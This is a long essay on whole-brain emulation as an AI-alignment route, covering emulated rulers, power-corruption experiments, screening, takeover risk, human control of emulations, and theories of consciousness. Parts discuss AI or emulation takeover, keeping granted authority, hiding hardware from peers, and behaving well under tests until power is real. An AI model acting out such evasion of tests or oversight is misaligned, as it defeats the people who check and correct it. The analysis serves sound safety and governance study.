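Wyeth is more hopeful than most of the discussion above would suggest. He works on AI alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what people want. He regards a faster copy of oneself as proof that a more capable mind can share a less capable one's aims, though he suspects it is essentially the only example. He divides this view into four claims. The right-hand column, which is not his, gives a result that would count against each claim.

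| Claim | Wyeth's definition | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak upload sufficiency | A typical emulation cares at least a little about its original. | Typical emulations don't mind whether their originals live or die. |
| Strong upload sufficiency | Near-perfect alignment between emulation and original is possible, even with the emulation serving only what the original wanted before the upload. | Every emulation sooner or later puts its own interests first. |
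| Weak upload necessity | In practice it is very difficult to build a smarter agent aligned to a typical person unless an emulation of her is at its core. | Engineers find a workable way to do it without modelling her whole mind. |
| Strong upload necessity | No perfectly aligned successor is possible unless it is an emulation. | A single such successor exists. |

His case for weak sufficiency rests mostly on introspection. He would not exploit his own emulation, and he thinks that as an emulation he would feel attached to his original and guard him from danger. He admits that running an upload 10,000 times faster than everything around it until it went insane could break the bond, but says that a competent project wouldn't do this. Weak sufficiency seems plausible for the first few subjective decades, but an all-powerful emulation that cared a little about its original would protect only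 that one person. Everyone else's safety would depend on how it felt about them.

His case for strong sufficiency relies on people so sentimental about their originals that they would serve them under almost any circumstances short of torture. He thinks the claim is roughly true of some people and false of others. He also suspects that strong sufficiency would decay into weak sufficiency, or something worse, without deliberate countermeasures, because an emulation would have to keep studying its original to know what she currently wanted.

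Wyeth's argument for necessity starts from the complexity of a person's values. An AI system that learns what someone wants by watching her can serve her in new situations only if it predicts what she would want there. Wyeth thinks that for a wide enough range of tasks, its model of her would have to become a full emulation. People also have wishes about themselves. Wyeth wants to spend ten thousand years solving mathematical problems, and he wouldn't be satisfied if someone else solved them. He finds strong necessity "reasonably plausible" and believes in necessity more firmly than in sufficiency.

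Altruists, parents and close friends look like counterexamples, since they serve people they are not copies of. Wyeth replies that altruists usually care less about others than those others care about themselves, that parents partly shape their children's values to match their own, and that close friends have detailed mental models of each other. These replies defend strong necessity, which is only about perfect alignment, better than they defend weak necessity. A good nurse can do almost everything a patient wants without anything like a full emulation of the patient, so imperfect service may be much easier to achieve than perfect alignment, and most people would settle for it.

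Another commenter thought that Wyeth's argument depended on an unsettled philosophical question: whether there are correct ways to turn someone's muddled feelings into definite preferences. If there are, an AI system could apply them without running a copy of the person's mind, while an emulation might never discover them and would be the worse guide to what the person should want. Wyeth answered that his plan only needs some uploads to work this out eventually, and that they would have plenty of time once the immediate danger from AI had passed. The same commenter noted that some people want power or knowledge for themselves and would gain nothing from a copy having it. Wyeth also says that an emulation may not be good enough for people whose wishes are closely tied to who and where they are.

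Wyeth proposes training a program from scratch to imitate a living person, without waiting for brain scanning. The program would be given recordings from her brain to make her actions easier to predict. As training went on, the recordings would become increasingly out of date, so that the program had to predict her decisions instead of reading them off. The original would stay alive, which most discussions of loyalty to her assume and destructive scanning rules out. But machine learning would have to fill in even more than it would with a scan. Wyeth accepts that predicting someone can take more intelligence than being her, so the program might contain a cleverer mind with aims of its own. He hopes, though nobody has tested this, that enough brain data would make prediction nearly as easy as simulation, so that no such mind would be needed.

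A commenter on the post said that his values had changed over the past ten years, so a much faster copy of him would soon diverge from him. Wyeth replied that people usually endorse the ways their values change. The commenter answered that people would endorse any change, because they judge it by the values it produced. He guessed that this circularity explained 70% of the approval, and that another 20% was people justifying their past decisions. Only the remaining 10% would reflect changes that the earlier self would have welcomed. He could imagine being horrified by who he would become after a few centuries. Wyeth thought his own past self would approve of him, and said that adults are far more stable than children.

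The commenter is right that approving of a change in values afterward proves little. A man who had gradually become cruel might approve of what he had become. Some evidence supports Wyeth's point about stability, but it covers only human lifetimes, and a fast emulation would live through a human lifetime in about a month.

Saved copies of an emulation's earlier states could settle part of this dispute. Someone could run an old copy, show it what its successor now believes and does, and ask whether it approves. The successor would have to stay out of the conversation, since a mind with centuries more experience might be able to persuade its younger self of anything. The younger self could also be wrong. A slaveholder's saved state, for example, would object to a successor who had freed his slaves. The younger self's answer would therefore show how much the emulation's values had changed, but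 not whether they had changed for the worse.

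## Whether emulated people would rule well

If a faithful copy keeps its original's values for as long as it holds office, it will have that person's judgement and faults. Anyone who proposes giving it power over the world therefore has to ask whether any human being is good enough for the job.

How well emulated people would rule depends largely on how power is shared. One emulation might rule alone, or a small group chosen for wisdom or good character might rule together. Emulations of thousands or millions of different people might govern through something like ordinary politics. Or emulations might do most of the work of government while biological humans kept final authority.

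### What fast minds could offer a government

In his Scientific American essay, Baum conceded that fast minds might solve problems such as global warming and nuclear weapons before these got out of control. Their most obvious advantage is time to think. The Cuban missile crisis lasted thirteen days, which an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would experience as more than 35 years. But news would still arrive at the ordinary pace, and an emulated president could not have worked out by thinking alone what the captain of one Soviet submarine was about to do.

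An emulation could provide nearly all of this benefit without holding any office. It could spend a subjective year on the problem overnight and give a human president several options by morning, with the case against each. Giving it authority would add to the benefit only when a human decision would come too late, for example if an intruder were erasing emulations within minutes.

Climate change is harder to solve by thinking. Emulated engineers could design cheaper batteries and reactors as employees of ordinary companies, but governments have been slow to cut emissions largely because people disagree about who should pay. An emulation with authority could impose an answer by overruling people, but a human dictator could do the same.

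It is doubtful that emulated rulers would take better care of the long-term future. An emulation with good backups might expect to be alive in 200 years, whereas a politician may think mainly about the next election. But a fast emulation would experience more time before any future event. At 1,000 times human speed, a flood fifty calendar years from now is 50,000 subjective years away. If the emulation cared 1% less about each successive subjective year, it would value a benefit one calendar year away at about 1/23,000 of its value today. It could shorten the wait by running slowly, but would then lose its extra time to think. It also wouldn't need food or mild weather, so it might plan far ahead and still neglect what biological people need.

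Baum's Scientific American essay also describes Hanson's view that uploads would be smarter, more rational and generally more successful than biological humans. In Hanson's scenario, employers copy the most productive workers, so uploads may well be better at their jobs. But an excellent lawyer can be a poor judge of what other people deserve, and centuries of extra thought might only give her better arguments for the opinions she started with.

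### What experiments have found about power

Many rulers have behaved terribly in office, but their records don't show whether power changed them or whether ruthless people were more likely to get it. Experimenters can separate these explanations by assigning power at random. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues did this with real money in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015).

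The researchers divided 478 students at a Swiss business school into leaders and followers, and each of the 162 leaders made one anonymous decision about how to pay the group. By default, a leader with one follower received 220 points and the follower received 190. The leader could instead give up 10 points to raise the follower's pay by 20, or take 50 more points and cut the follower's pay by 60. They gave some leaders more power by assigning them three followers instead of one, adding a fourth option that raised the leader's pay by 150 points and cut the followers' pay by 180 in total, or doing both. The table gives the estimated chance that a leader took extra money at the group's expense.

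| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

These results may reflect greater temptation more than any change in character. The fourth option tripled the most a leader could gain, and when a leader with three followers took 50 points, each follower lost 20 instead of 60. But anyone who ruled the world would face the same temptation on a much larger scale, since taking one dollar from each of eight billion people would yield $8 billion.

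In a second experiment, 168 leaders made fifteen decisions each. Beforehand, the researchers asked all participants what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3% said the leader should take the extra money. The researchers then gave 72 randomly chosen leaders two more followers after five rounds, and access to the most lucrative option after ten. Among leaders who had not endorsed taking the money, 47% of those whose power never grew kept to that standard throughout the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of those who gained power.

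Leaders who scored higher on a test of honesty took less at first, but Bendahan and colleagues found no sign that honesty protected them from corruption as their power grew. Power had a larger effect on leaders with more testosterone, but other researchers should replicate that result before anyone uses hormone levels to choose rulers.

Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019) used the same design in *Does power corrupt the mind?*, with 445 students, 177 of them leaders. Leaders with more payout options again behaved more selfishly. Having more followers made leaders' reasoning about moral dilemmas less principled, but the evidence that this led them to take more money was only suggestive.

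Much of the other research on power is weaker. Giurge and colleagues point out that most experiments ask people to remember a time when they had power, or cast them as managers, and that participants may guess what the researchers expect and act accordingly. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 results covering 14,871 people and found that a temporary sense of power had no significant average effect on helpful behaviour. A related finding, that winners are more likely to cheat, did not replicate in two new experiments designed to have a 95% chance of detecting it, according to the researchers' account in Medical Xpress (2022).

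There is therefore decent evidence that ordinary people take more for themselves when a position offers them more to take, but little evidence that merely feeling powerful makes people less kind. We can't infer from these experiments how likely an emulated ruler is to become a tyrant. The students played anonymously for less than $100 each, whereas a ruler would already have everything money can buy, would often act in public, and could have people killed. The experiments do suggest that her honesty and stated principles before taking office would be a poor guarantee of how she would rule, because most of the students who gained power broke a standard they had set themselves.

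### Who would be copied first

Emulated rulers would probably come from the first people to be scanned. If a scan cost trillions of dollars, only governments and perhaps a few very large companies could pay for it, and their leaders might choose to be scanned themselves. If the price fell to a few billion, some rich individuals could also pay for it. Because the standard method destroys the brain, volunteers would mostly be people who were already dying, who believed they would survive as the copy, or who took risks lightly.

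Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, worry that malevolent people would be overrepresented among those emulated. By malevolent they mean highly manipulative, narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic. Such people often crave power, and their traits may help them get it. Althaus and Baumann also cite research that links psychopathy to extreme risk-taking. A dangerous procedure that offered immortality and a chance to rule might therefore attract malevolent people disproportionately.

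They think malevolent leaders make wars, reckless decisions and lasting tyranny more likely, but call the evidence for these links "fairly weak". They also note that historians may see more signs of malevolence in leaders who did great harm than in those who did good.

Althaus and Baumann would like to screen the first people to be uploaded, but nobody has a reliable test. Candidates can lie in interviews and on questionnaires. Psychologists have mostly studied psychopaths who ended up in prison, whereas the most dangerous candidates would be charming, patient and good at hiding what they are. Former colleagues might expose some of them, but others will have fooled their colleagues too. Brain measurements might be harder to cheat but would need much more research.

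Testers could also stage situations in which copies of a candidate seemed to have real power, as Shulman proposed for soldiers. However, a clever candidate would expect this. She could decide before the scan to behave well until she was certain that her power was real, and every copy would wake with that intention.

The pool of candidates matters as much as the test. Althaus and Baumann observe that leaders chosen at random would be as likely to be malevolent as anyone else, which may be better than a contest that the most ruthless tend to win. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the general population and 10% of volunteers are malevolent, and that a test catches 90% of malevolent candidates and wrongly rejects 5% of the others. The table gives the chance that at least one ruler is malevolent.

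| Number of rulers | Chosen by lottery, then tested | Chosen from volunteers, then tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 65% | almost certain |

A larger group of rulers is more likely to include someone malevolent but suffers less from it. A malevolent sole ruler would have all the power. A thousand rulers would include about one malevolent person if chosen by lottery, or about twelve if drawn from volunteers, and the rest could outvote them. A lottery would be hard to keep random, though, because it would have to let winners refuse a procedure that destroys the brain, and those who accepted would be volunteers too.

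### If someone seizes power

Screening works only if somebody appoints the rulers. An emulation might take power by force, or a human might do so with an army of emulations. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, compared a takeover by a person using AI with one by AI itself. In what he calls a rough research note, he leans towards thinking the AI takeover would be less bad.

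He starts with how each kind of mind acquires its motives. Selfishness and cruelty often benefited our ancestors, and selfishness still often benefits people today. Developers, by contrast, reward AI systems for being helpful and honest, and can watch them much more closely than society watches people. But he thinks comparing an average person with an average AI system isn't enough, because only an unusual person or AI system would take over the world.

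If an AI system took over, something in its training must have gone wrong. Davidson thinks the training might have failed mainly at making the system accept human control, and might still have given it values that most people would recognise as good. He thinks a person who took over would probably be self-obsessed and callous, and might also be vengeful or sadistic, which is less likely in AI. He also expects a person to make more disastrous mistakes, unless they followed AI advice.

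This argument depends on developers continuing to make decent AI systems. Davidson concedes that future systems may learn mostly from automatically scored tasks, which reward getting things done and could give them goals of almost no value to people. His description of AI systems as "really nice and ethical" also looks too generous after the break-ins by AI agents in 2026.

An emulation that seized power might have a human capacity for revenge and cruelty, and its speed and copies would make it much harder to remove than a human dictator. But Davidson's argument is mostly about the kind of person who would seize power, so it applies much less to an emulation that others had chosen and tested.

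Davidson also offers a reason for hope. Many ruthless people behave badly to get ahead, and someone who already ruled a rich world would have less to gain from it. But *3. Uploading*, a LessWrong post, argues that dictators also want obedience, admiration and security, and that they almost never retire because they have made too many enemies to do so safely. This may be too sweeping, since Althaus and Baumann list several leaders who rose within autocratic regimes and used their power relatively well, including Juan Carlos I, under whom Spain became a democracy.

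Emulated rulers, however, would have more to fear from their enemies than human rulers do. A deposed human dictator faces prison or death, but the enemies of a deposed emulation could copy him and punish the copies for what would feel like centuries. An emulated ruler who feared this would have even more reason to hold on to power.

### Whether emulations could restrain one another

If several emulations ruled together and one was bad, the others could perhaps stop it. Wyeth, who proposed uploading as a way to align AI, wants to upload more than ten people once the technology is proven, and eventually perhaps everyone. If some turned out to be evil, he says, the others would have to band together and enforce norms, as people do now.

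In the comments on Wyeth's post, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, objected that some people would do terrible things with the resources of entire stars or galaxies, which scared him, and that others would waste them. Wyeth replied that good government could prevent the terrible uses, but admitted that the record so far is poor, since societies that have laws against cruelty to animals also have factory farms. He thought surveillance might be easier among emulations, though far more suffering would be possible. He was less bothered by waste because he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, and losing 10 or 20% of what humanity might achieve seemed a smaller problem.

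Wyeth suggested choosing the first few batches of people for their philosophical competence, so that they wouldn't make an early mistake permanent. Dai said this would relieve his concern but create another, because many people would object that the group didn't represent them. For example, he thought philosophical competence was correlated with atheism, so atheists would be heavily overrepresented.

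Dai also asked why the first uploads would upload everyone else once they had power. Wyeth couldn't guarantee that they would. He said that if he were one of them, he would probably upload many rationalists next (people from the community around LessWrong) and wouldn't try to rule alone. His answer rather supports Dai's worry about representation, since the second batch would resemble the first.

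Both men seem to assume that the people who do the philosophy would also hold the power. A small group of competent emulations could instead draft proposals for a larger, more representative body to accept or reject. This would be slower, and the larger body might reject good ideas, but religious people would have less to fear from a committee of atheists if it could only advise.

Mutual restraint also requires the rulers to stay roughly equal in power. Suppose ten emulations start with the same amount of hardware. Nine double theirs every month, and the tenth finds a way to double its own every three weeks. After about seven months, the tenth has more than the other nine put together. At 1,000 times human speed, the others would have almost 600 subjective years to notice, so they could probably act in time unless the tenth hid its hardware. A ruling group would therefore need joint inspections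 like those Shulman designed for rival governments.

A large and varied population of emulations would be harder for one person to dominate, and no individual's peculiarities would matter much. But creating it would require scanning many people, and easy copying might soon reduce its variety to that of a few successful clans. Its checks and balances would mainly protect emulations. As Wyeth's example of factory farming suggests, people can restrain one another fairly well and still treat outsiders terribly. Emulations might live together in peace but neglect biological humans, whose work they would no longer need.

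### Leaving biological humans in charge

Keeping emulations under the authority of biological humans would protect them better while it lasted. A human government that employed emulations as advisers, engineers and diplomats would get most of the benefits of their speed and could dismiss those who served it badly.

But that authority might become a formality. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that as AI replaces human labour and thought, it can weaken the control people have over the economy and the state, including the control they have through voting, without any sudden takeover. Emulations could do the same. Governments now need people to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers, and a government that got all this from emulations could more easily ignore its voters.

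Human ministers would also struggle to supervise advisers who did years of work overnight, and would have to rely on the advisers' own summaries. To make these harder to slant, the government could put the same question separately to emulations of several different people and have humans investigate any disagreements. Copies of one person would be less useful for this, because they would tend to share the same blind spots.

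Emergencies are the best argument for giving emulations some real authority, and a parliament could lend it to them for a short time. But even 24 hours would give fast emulations plenty of time to plan how to keep it. It would be safer to authorise particular actions in advance, such as disconnecting a network under attack, and to leave the electricity supply under human control.

*3. Uploading* doubts that ordinary human institutions could control enhanced uploads. It argues that policing them would require an AI legal system that is reliably aligned and at least twice as intelligent as the cleverest upload. People would therefore have to solve AI alignment before uploading could be safe, whereas Wyeth hopes that uploading will help to solve it. Such a system could probably also give most of the advice that makes emulated rulers attractive.

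Without that system, humans would have to rely on cruder limits on how fast emulations ran, how many copies existed and who controlled the hardware. These limits would lose some of the benefit of speed and might be unfair to the emulations. But a government could relax them as it learned whom to trust, whereas it might never be able to remove an emulated ruler who ruled badly.

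## Whether emulations would be conscious

An emulation could do everything discussed so far without feeling anything. An unconscious copy of a lawyer would draft the same contracts as the original, and one of a general would give the same orders. But if such copies replaced people, there might be nobody left to enjoy the world they ran.

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth uses the philosopher Thomas Nagel's definition of consciousness, under which an organism is conscious if "there is something it is like to be that organism". It probably feels like something to be a bat but not to be a stone. Intelligence is separate from consciousness because it concerns what a system can do.

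We usually judge whether others are conscious from what they say and do, and from their having brains and bodies like ours. Behavior is nearly useless as evidence for an emulation, because its builders would adjust it until it behaved like the original. It would complain of a headache whether or not it felt one. If it denied having feelings, most people would conclude that the copying had failed. To learn more, we would need a theory of which physical facts produce experience.

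### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Functionalism is the view that mental states depend on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever those parts are made of. Computational functionalism adds that the right computation is enough for consciousness. If that is true, a faithful emulation would be conscious on any computer that could run it.

The best-known argument for this kind of view is in the philosopher David Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). (Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red.) A brain can be described by listing its parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which those states and the brain's inputs determine what happens next. Chalmers argues that any system matching this list closely enough to share all the brain's behavioural tendencies would also have the same experiences. He thinks a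 list of neurons would probably be detailed enough.

Suppose he is wrong, and a silicon system that matches a certain man's brain in this way feels nothing. Surgeons could gradually turn the man into such a system. They replace one neuron with a chip that receives the same electrical and chemical signals and sends the same responses. Then they replace its neighbour, connect the two chips directly, and continue until no neurons remain. The man's behaviour never changes, because each chip does what its neuron did. He sits at a basketball game with a throbbing headache, admiring the bright red and yellow uniforms.

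If a person is conscious before his neurons are replaced one by one and feels nothing afterwards, his experience must either vanish at one step or fade over many. If it vanishes, then replacing a single neuron, or even a few molecules, could end all his visual experience. Chalmers points out that no known fundamental law of nature contains such a jump.

If experience fades as silicon replaces the neurons, then partway through, the man Chalmers calls Joe sees pale pink instead of bright red and feels a mild twinge instead of a headache. Yet Joe sincerely says that the colours are vivid and his headache is severe. His reasoning works exactly as it did before, so he isn't ill or confused. Chalmers finds it implausible that a rational person could be so wrong about everything he feels. He concludes that the experience wouldn't fade and that the silicon system would be conscious.

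This leaves open whether the silicon system might see blue where the man sees red. Chalmers's second argument supposes that it does. Somewhere in the series there must then be two stages that differ in at most a tenth of the brain but have noticeably different experiences. Surgeons install the silicon version of that tenth beside the man's own neurons, with a switch between them. As someone flips the switch, his experience of the apple in front of him changes from red to blue and back. He doesn't notice the change, because his brain functions identically in both positions. Chalmers thinks this is even harder to believe than Joe's mistake.

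The argument needs another step to cover an emulation on an ordinary computer, because each chip in the story replaces one neuron, whereas a processor would calculate the activity of many neurons in turn. Chalmers imagines replacing the neurons with tiny people, who gradually take over one another's jobs and keep written records, until one of them does all the work. He argues that if the pattern of causes survives among the marks on paper, the experience survives too. That is much harder to accept than the claim that experience survives replacing one neuron with a chip, but anyone who thinks a program on a conventional computer could be conscious has to accept something like it.

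### Which premises the critics reject

The philosopher John Searle denied that the man's judgements would stay the same. In his version, the man realises he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice say that he sees a red object. Chalmers replies that no part of the brain could hold this new belief, since the remaining neurons are doing what they always did and Searle is unlikely to attribute the belief to the chips. This reply seems right unless beliefs can exist independently of the brain.

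Ned Block, another philosopher, rejects the premise that experience would stay the same. According to Seth, Block thinks the argument begs the question, because if the material matters, replacing it would change what the man feels. Seth adds, citing research, that people can undergo a change in experience without noticing it. Chalmers designed his second story to meet this objection by having the man look straight at the apple and pay full attention. But the surgeons may also have replaced the parts of the brain that he uses to examine his own experience. Both sides would predict that he reports no change, so his report can't settle the dispute.

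Andreas Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, relies partly on the idea that consciousness has vague boundaries. If it does, there may be stages at which Joe is neither definitely conscious nor definitely not, just as some men are borderline bald. That makes it less clear that Joe is a conscious person making an enormous mistake.

Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao, whose arguments Seth summarises, doubt that chips could do everything neurons do. Nitric oxide, for example, carries signals by drifting freely through cell membranes, so replacement chips would have to detect it in an impractical number of places. Some neurons also seem to fire partly to protect themselves from harmful chemicals, which ties their signalling to their metabolism. Electronic hardware can also depend on its physical properties. When Adrian Thompson used an evolution-like process to configure chips,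 some of the results worked only at certain room temperatures, which a wiring diagram would not have revealed. If evolved brains depend on their material in similar ways, a silicon copy would behave differently and there would be less reason to think it conscious.

Chalmers answers that such a copy wouldn't have the same organisation, so his principle wouldn't apply to it. Mogensen likewise notes that the principle could hold even if only neurons and similar cells can support consciousness. This protects the principle but makes it less useful, because it may not apply to the emulations people can actually build. An emulation doesn't have to fit inside a living brain, though, and could simulate the nitric oxide as well. Whether the principle applies then depends on how much detail its builders can simulate. A program whose learning rules they had partly invented might pass every test of behaviour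 and still lack the organisation that Chalmers requires.

### Why the computer's wiring might matter

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, implies that even a perfect simulation might feel nothing. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* that the theory starts from five features its supporters think every experience has: it exists for its subject, is specific, forms a single whole, has definite limits and has a structure. Supporters then look for physical systems with matching features, counting only the power of a system's parts to affect one another.

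In principle, a researcher would put the parts of a system into every possible state and record what happened next. She would then choose a group of parts and cut it in two in the way that made the least difference. If even this cut changed how the group constrained its own past and future states, the group would be integrated, and φs is the amount of integration. According to the theory, the group with the highest φs is conscious, and no group that overlaps it is. A second quantity, Φ, measures how much consciousness there is by adding up the causes and effects that the conscious group's parts specify and the relations between them.

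Neurons in a brain act on one another directly, but in an ordinary computer the number representing one simulated neuron has no direct effect on the number representing another. A processor fetches both, does the arithmetic, stores the result, and then uses the same circuits for other neurons. The theory applies to those circuits, and their wiring stays the same whatever program they run.

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, applied the theory to pairs of very simple systems in which a basic computer exactly simulated a small network of on–off units. By the theory's measures, the computer never had the same experience as the network, although it performed the same function. They concluded that a computer might be able to simulate all the neurons in a person's brain without having that person's experiences. This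 extrapolates from toy systems to a data centre, but the theory gives no obvious reason why size alone would change the result.

The theory doesn't rule out conscious machines. Marshall and colleagues leave open whether a computer could be conscious because of its physical structure rather than its program. According to *AI and Consciousness*, the theory even implies that engineers could easily build machines with any degree of consciousness. An emulation on neuromorphic hardware, with a physical circuit for each neuron, might therefore be conscious. If governments accepted the theory, they could require emulations to run on such hardware, although this would make the emulations harder to copy and move.

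Functionalists object that the theory's most important claim may be untestable. Signals in the brain travel in loops, but engineers could in principle build a network without loops that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) accepts that such a network could do anything a conscious system does and still be unconscious. Both systems would give identical answers to every question about what they felt. If experimenters have to rely on what subjects report, no experiment could show that one system was conscious and the other wasn't. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) discusses this objection, known as the "unfolding argument".

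Marshall and colleagues would test the theory on healthy adults first and then extend it to harder cases. That is a reasonable way to study anaesthesia or sleep. But all human brains have similar wiring, so success with people would not show whether consciousness depends on the wiring or on the functions it performs.

The theory also implies that Joe's predicament would be normal. If engineers moved an emulation from neuromorphic chips to an ordinary server midway through a sentence about its happiness, it would finish the sentence even though its happiness had disappeared. Supporters can accept this because they deny that experience has to show up in behaviour. Anyone persuaded by Chalmers's argument will see it as a serious problem for the theory.

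### Whether only living things can feel

Seth's version of biological naturalism holds that only living things can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them are. Seth thinks the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and corrects its predictions when they are wrong. Many of these predictions are about the body's condition, such as its blood pressure, and help keep it within safe limits. On his account, emotions and moods are how this regulation feels, which would explain why they feel good or bad.

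Seth thinks that even individual cells work to stay alive. A neuron continually rebuilds its own material and maintains the membrane that separates it from its surroundings, whereas a computer doesn't produce itself. He therefore sees no clear division in the brain between a program and the hardware it runs on. An emulation could calculate how a body stays alive without having a living body to maintain.

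He compares this with simulating the weather. A computer can simulate a storm without getting anything wet, so it might also simulate a brain without producing experience. In a more recent essay, *The Mythology of Conscious AI*, he calls consciousness "more likely a property of life than of computation" (quoted in *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*). The essay won the 2025 Berggruen Prize for essays in English (Gardels 2026, *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*).

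Seth says that his arguments do not disprove computational functionalism. He allows that something could be alive without being carbon-based, and thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things. A whole-brain emulation would be organised much like a brain, so he should presumably take it more seriously than a chatbot as a candidate for consciousness. On a weaker version of his view, life matters because living tissue has electrical fields and precise timing, which other hardware might reproduce. On a stronger version, metabolism itself is necessary, and no emulation on a digital computer could be conscious.

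Functionalists reply that some things are real even when a computer simulates them. In *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*, a LessWrong discussion, one contributor points out that a simulated calculator really does add and multiply. Seth accepts this for anything that consists of computation. The comparison with a storm therefore only restates the disagreement about whether consciousness, like addition, consists of computation.

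Johannes Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, also argues that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living things. If so, engineers might build them into a machine that wasn't alive. Functionalists can add that people with artificial hearts rely on a machine for part of what keeps them alive, yet are no less conscious. Seth could answer that their cells still maintain themselves. His evidence shows that metabolism and signalling are closely connected in brains, but not which of them experience depends on.

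Everyone we are sure is conscious has a working human brain, which combines the right functions, the right physical structure and living cells. An emulation on an ordinary computer would have only the right functions. The replacement argument gives functionalism an advantage, because defenders of each rival view have to accept that people could be badly wrong about their own feelings or that a faithful copy is impossible. But this advantage depends on a judgement about what is plausible, and it is much too small to justify certainty.

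### Whether the original would survive

Suppose a future scanner can record a woman's brain without harming it. She goes home, and an emulation of her starts running on a computer. It may be fully conscious and remember her childhood as vividly as she does, but if she is dying, she may find little comfort in its good health. A destructive scan would produce exactly the same emulation. Whether the emulation is conscious is a separate question from whether the woman survives as it.

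Philosophers mostly doubt that a person would survive being uploaded. The answers below are from professional philosophers in PhilPapers' 2020 *Survey Results*. Those not shown gave other answers or, on the question about AI, took neither side.

| Question | Accepted or leaned towards yes | Accepted or leaned towards no |
|---|---|---|
| Would you survive if a digital emulation replaced your brain? | 27% | 54% |
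| Would you survive a teletransporter that rebuilt you from new matter? | 35% | 40% |
| Will some future AI systems be conscious? | 39% | 27% |

The first row doesn't measure how many philosophers think an emulation would be conscious. Someone who stepped out of a teletransporter would have an ordinary living brain, so hardly anyone would doubt that he was conscious, yet 40% said that using the machine would mean death. Much of the pessimism about uploading is therefore probably about copying. Doubts about digital minds may explain why respondents were more pessimistic about uploading than about teletransportation, although fewer people answered the uploading question.

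Functionalism was the most popular theory of consciousness in the survey, but only 33% accepted or leaned towards it. The 39% who expected some future AI to be conscious may have been thinking of systems quite unlike emulations, and they answered before today's chatbots existed. *Digital Minds in 2025* describes a 2025 survey in which most of the experts gave conscious AI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, but people who study digital minds may be more sympathetic to the idea than other philosophers.

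Whether a person would survive uploading depends on what makes someone the same person over time. In the PhilPapers survey, 44% favoured a psychological view, on which people survive if their memories and character continue in the right way. This view supports the idea that people could survive uploading, but its supporters have to say what happens when one person has two successors. Another 19% favoured a biological view, on which a person dies when their body does. And 15% thought identity involves some further fact beyond body and psychology, in which case a perfect copy of either might not be enough.

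The method of uploading might also affect whether the person survives. Replacing neurons one at a time never stops the brain's activity, and each stage directly causes the next. A scan turns the brain into a file that could be stored for a century or used to start ten minds at once. Someone could reasonably think that a person survives the first procedure but not the second, even if both end with the same program. One objection is that if she would survive a replacement that took a year, it is hard to say why she wouldn't survive one that took an hour or a second.

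The rest of the world would have less reason to care whether an emulated ruler was the same person as her original, and little reason if the emulation was conscious and governed well. The question would matter far more if whole populations chose destructive uploading. If the pessimists were right that an upload is not the same person as the original, everyone who uploaded would die, even if happy successors took their place.

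### Replacing people with minds that might feel nothing

In his Scientific American essay, Baum considers the worst version of this outcome, in which unconscious and emotionless uploads replace humanity. This could happen without a war, because people might upload one by one after hearing uploaded friends describe how wonderful it was. Bostrom described a different danger, in which competition gradually removes consciousness, whereas the uploads in Baum's scenario would never have been conscious. Baum also worries that conscious uploads might have different and less pleasant emotions than ours.

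A calculation with invented numbers shows how the probability of consciousness affects the choice. In this example, a planet can support 10 billion people alone, 9 billion people alongside 40 billion emulations, or 50 billion emulations alone. Each conscious being counts as one good life, and an unconscious emulation counts as zero. If *p* is the probability that emulations are conscious, the expected number of good lives, in billions, is 10 for people alone, 9 + 40*p* for people and emulations together, and 50*p* for emulations alone.

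| Probability that emulations are conscious | People alone | People and emulations together | Emulations alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 9.4 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 10 | 13 | 5 |
| 20% | 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 50% | 10 | 29 | 25 |
| 90% | 10 | 45 | 45 |
| 100% | 10 | 49 | 50 |

Creating emulations alongside people is better than having people alone if the probability that emulations are conscious is above 2.5%. Replacing people with emulations is better than having people alone above 20%, but better than having both only above 90%. At 90%, replacing people and having both have the same expected value but different risks. If emulations are unconscious, a shared planet still has 9 billion people enjoying life, while a planet of only emulations has nobody enjoying it. Adding more emulations wouldn't spread this risk, because if one theory of consciousness is true of all of them, they are probably all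 conscious or all unconscious.

The 90% threshold depends on how many emulations could live on the resources of the people they replaced. In the table, 9 billion people are replaced by 10 billion emulations. If they could be replaced by 900 billion, the threshold would fall to 1%. Few people would accept a 99% risk of ending all human experience on that basis. The calculation treats lives as interchangeable, but people who already exist have a claim not to be killed or driven out for the sake of minds that might exist instead. Someone who sees no value in creating extra happy lives would also reject the calculation.

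Replacing people through falling birth rates would kill nobody, but it would be very hard to reverse. Suppose that 50 billion emulations could replace 10 billion people, that the probability that emulations are conscious is now 50%, and that researchers might soon find a trustworthy test for consciousness. Replacing people at once gives an expected 25 billion good lives. Waiting for the test, and replacing people only if emulations pass, gives 30 billion, because the people remain if the emulations fail. If no such test ever arrives, a society could live alongside emulations indefinitely without having to risk everything on whether they are conscious.

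The calculation also assumes that emulations would have good lives. If they were conscious and miserable, creating 40 billion of them would be a disaster, so even a small probability of consciousness is a reason to be careful about how we treat them. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) argue the same for AI systems that may merit moral concern.

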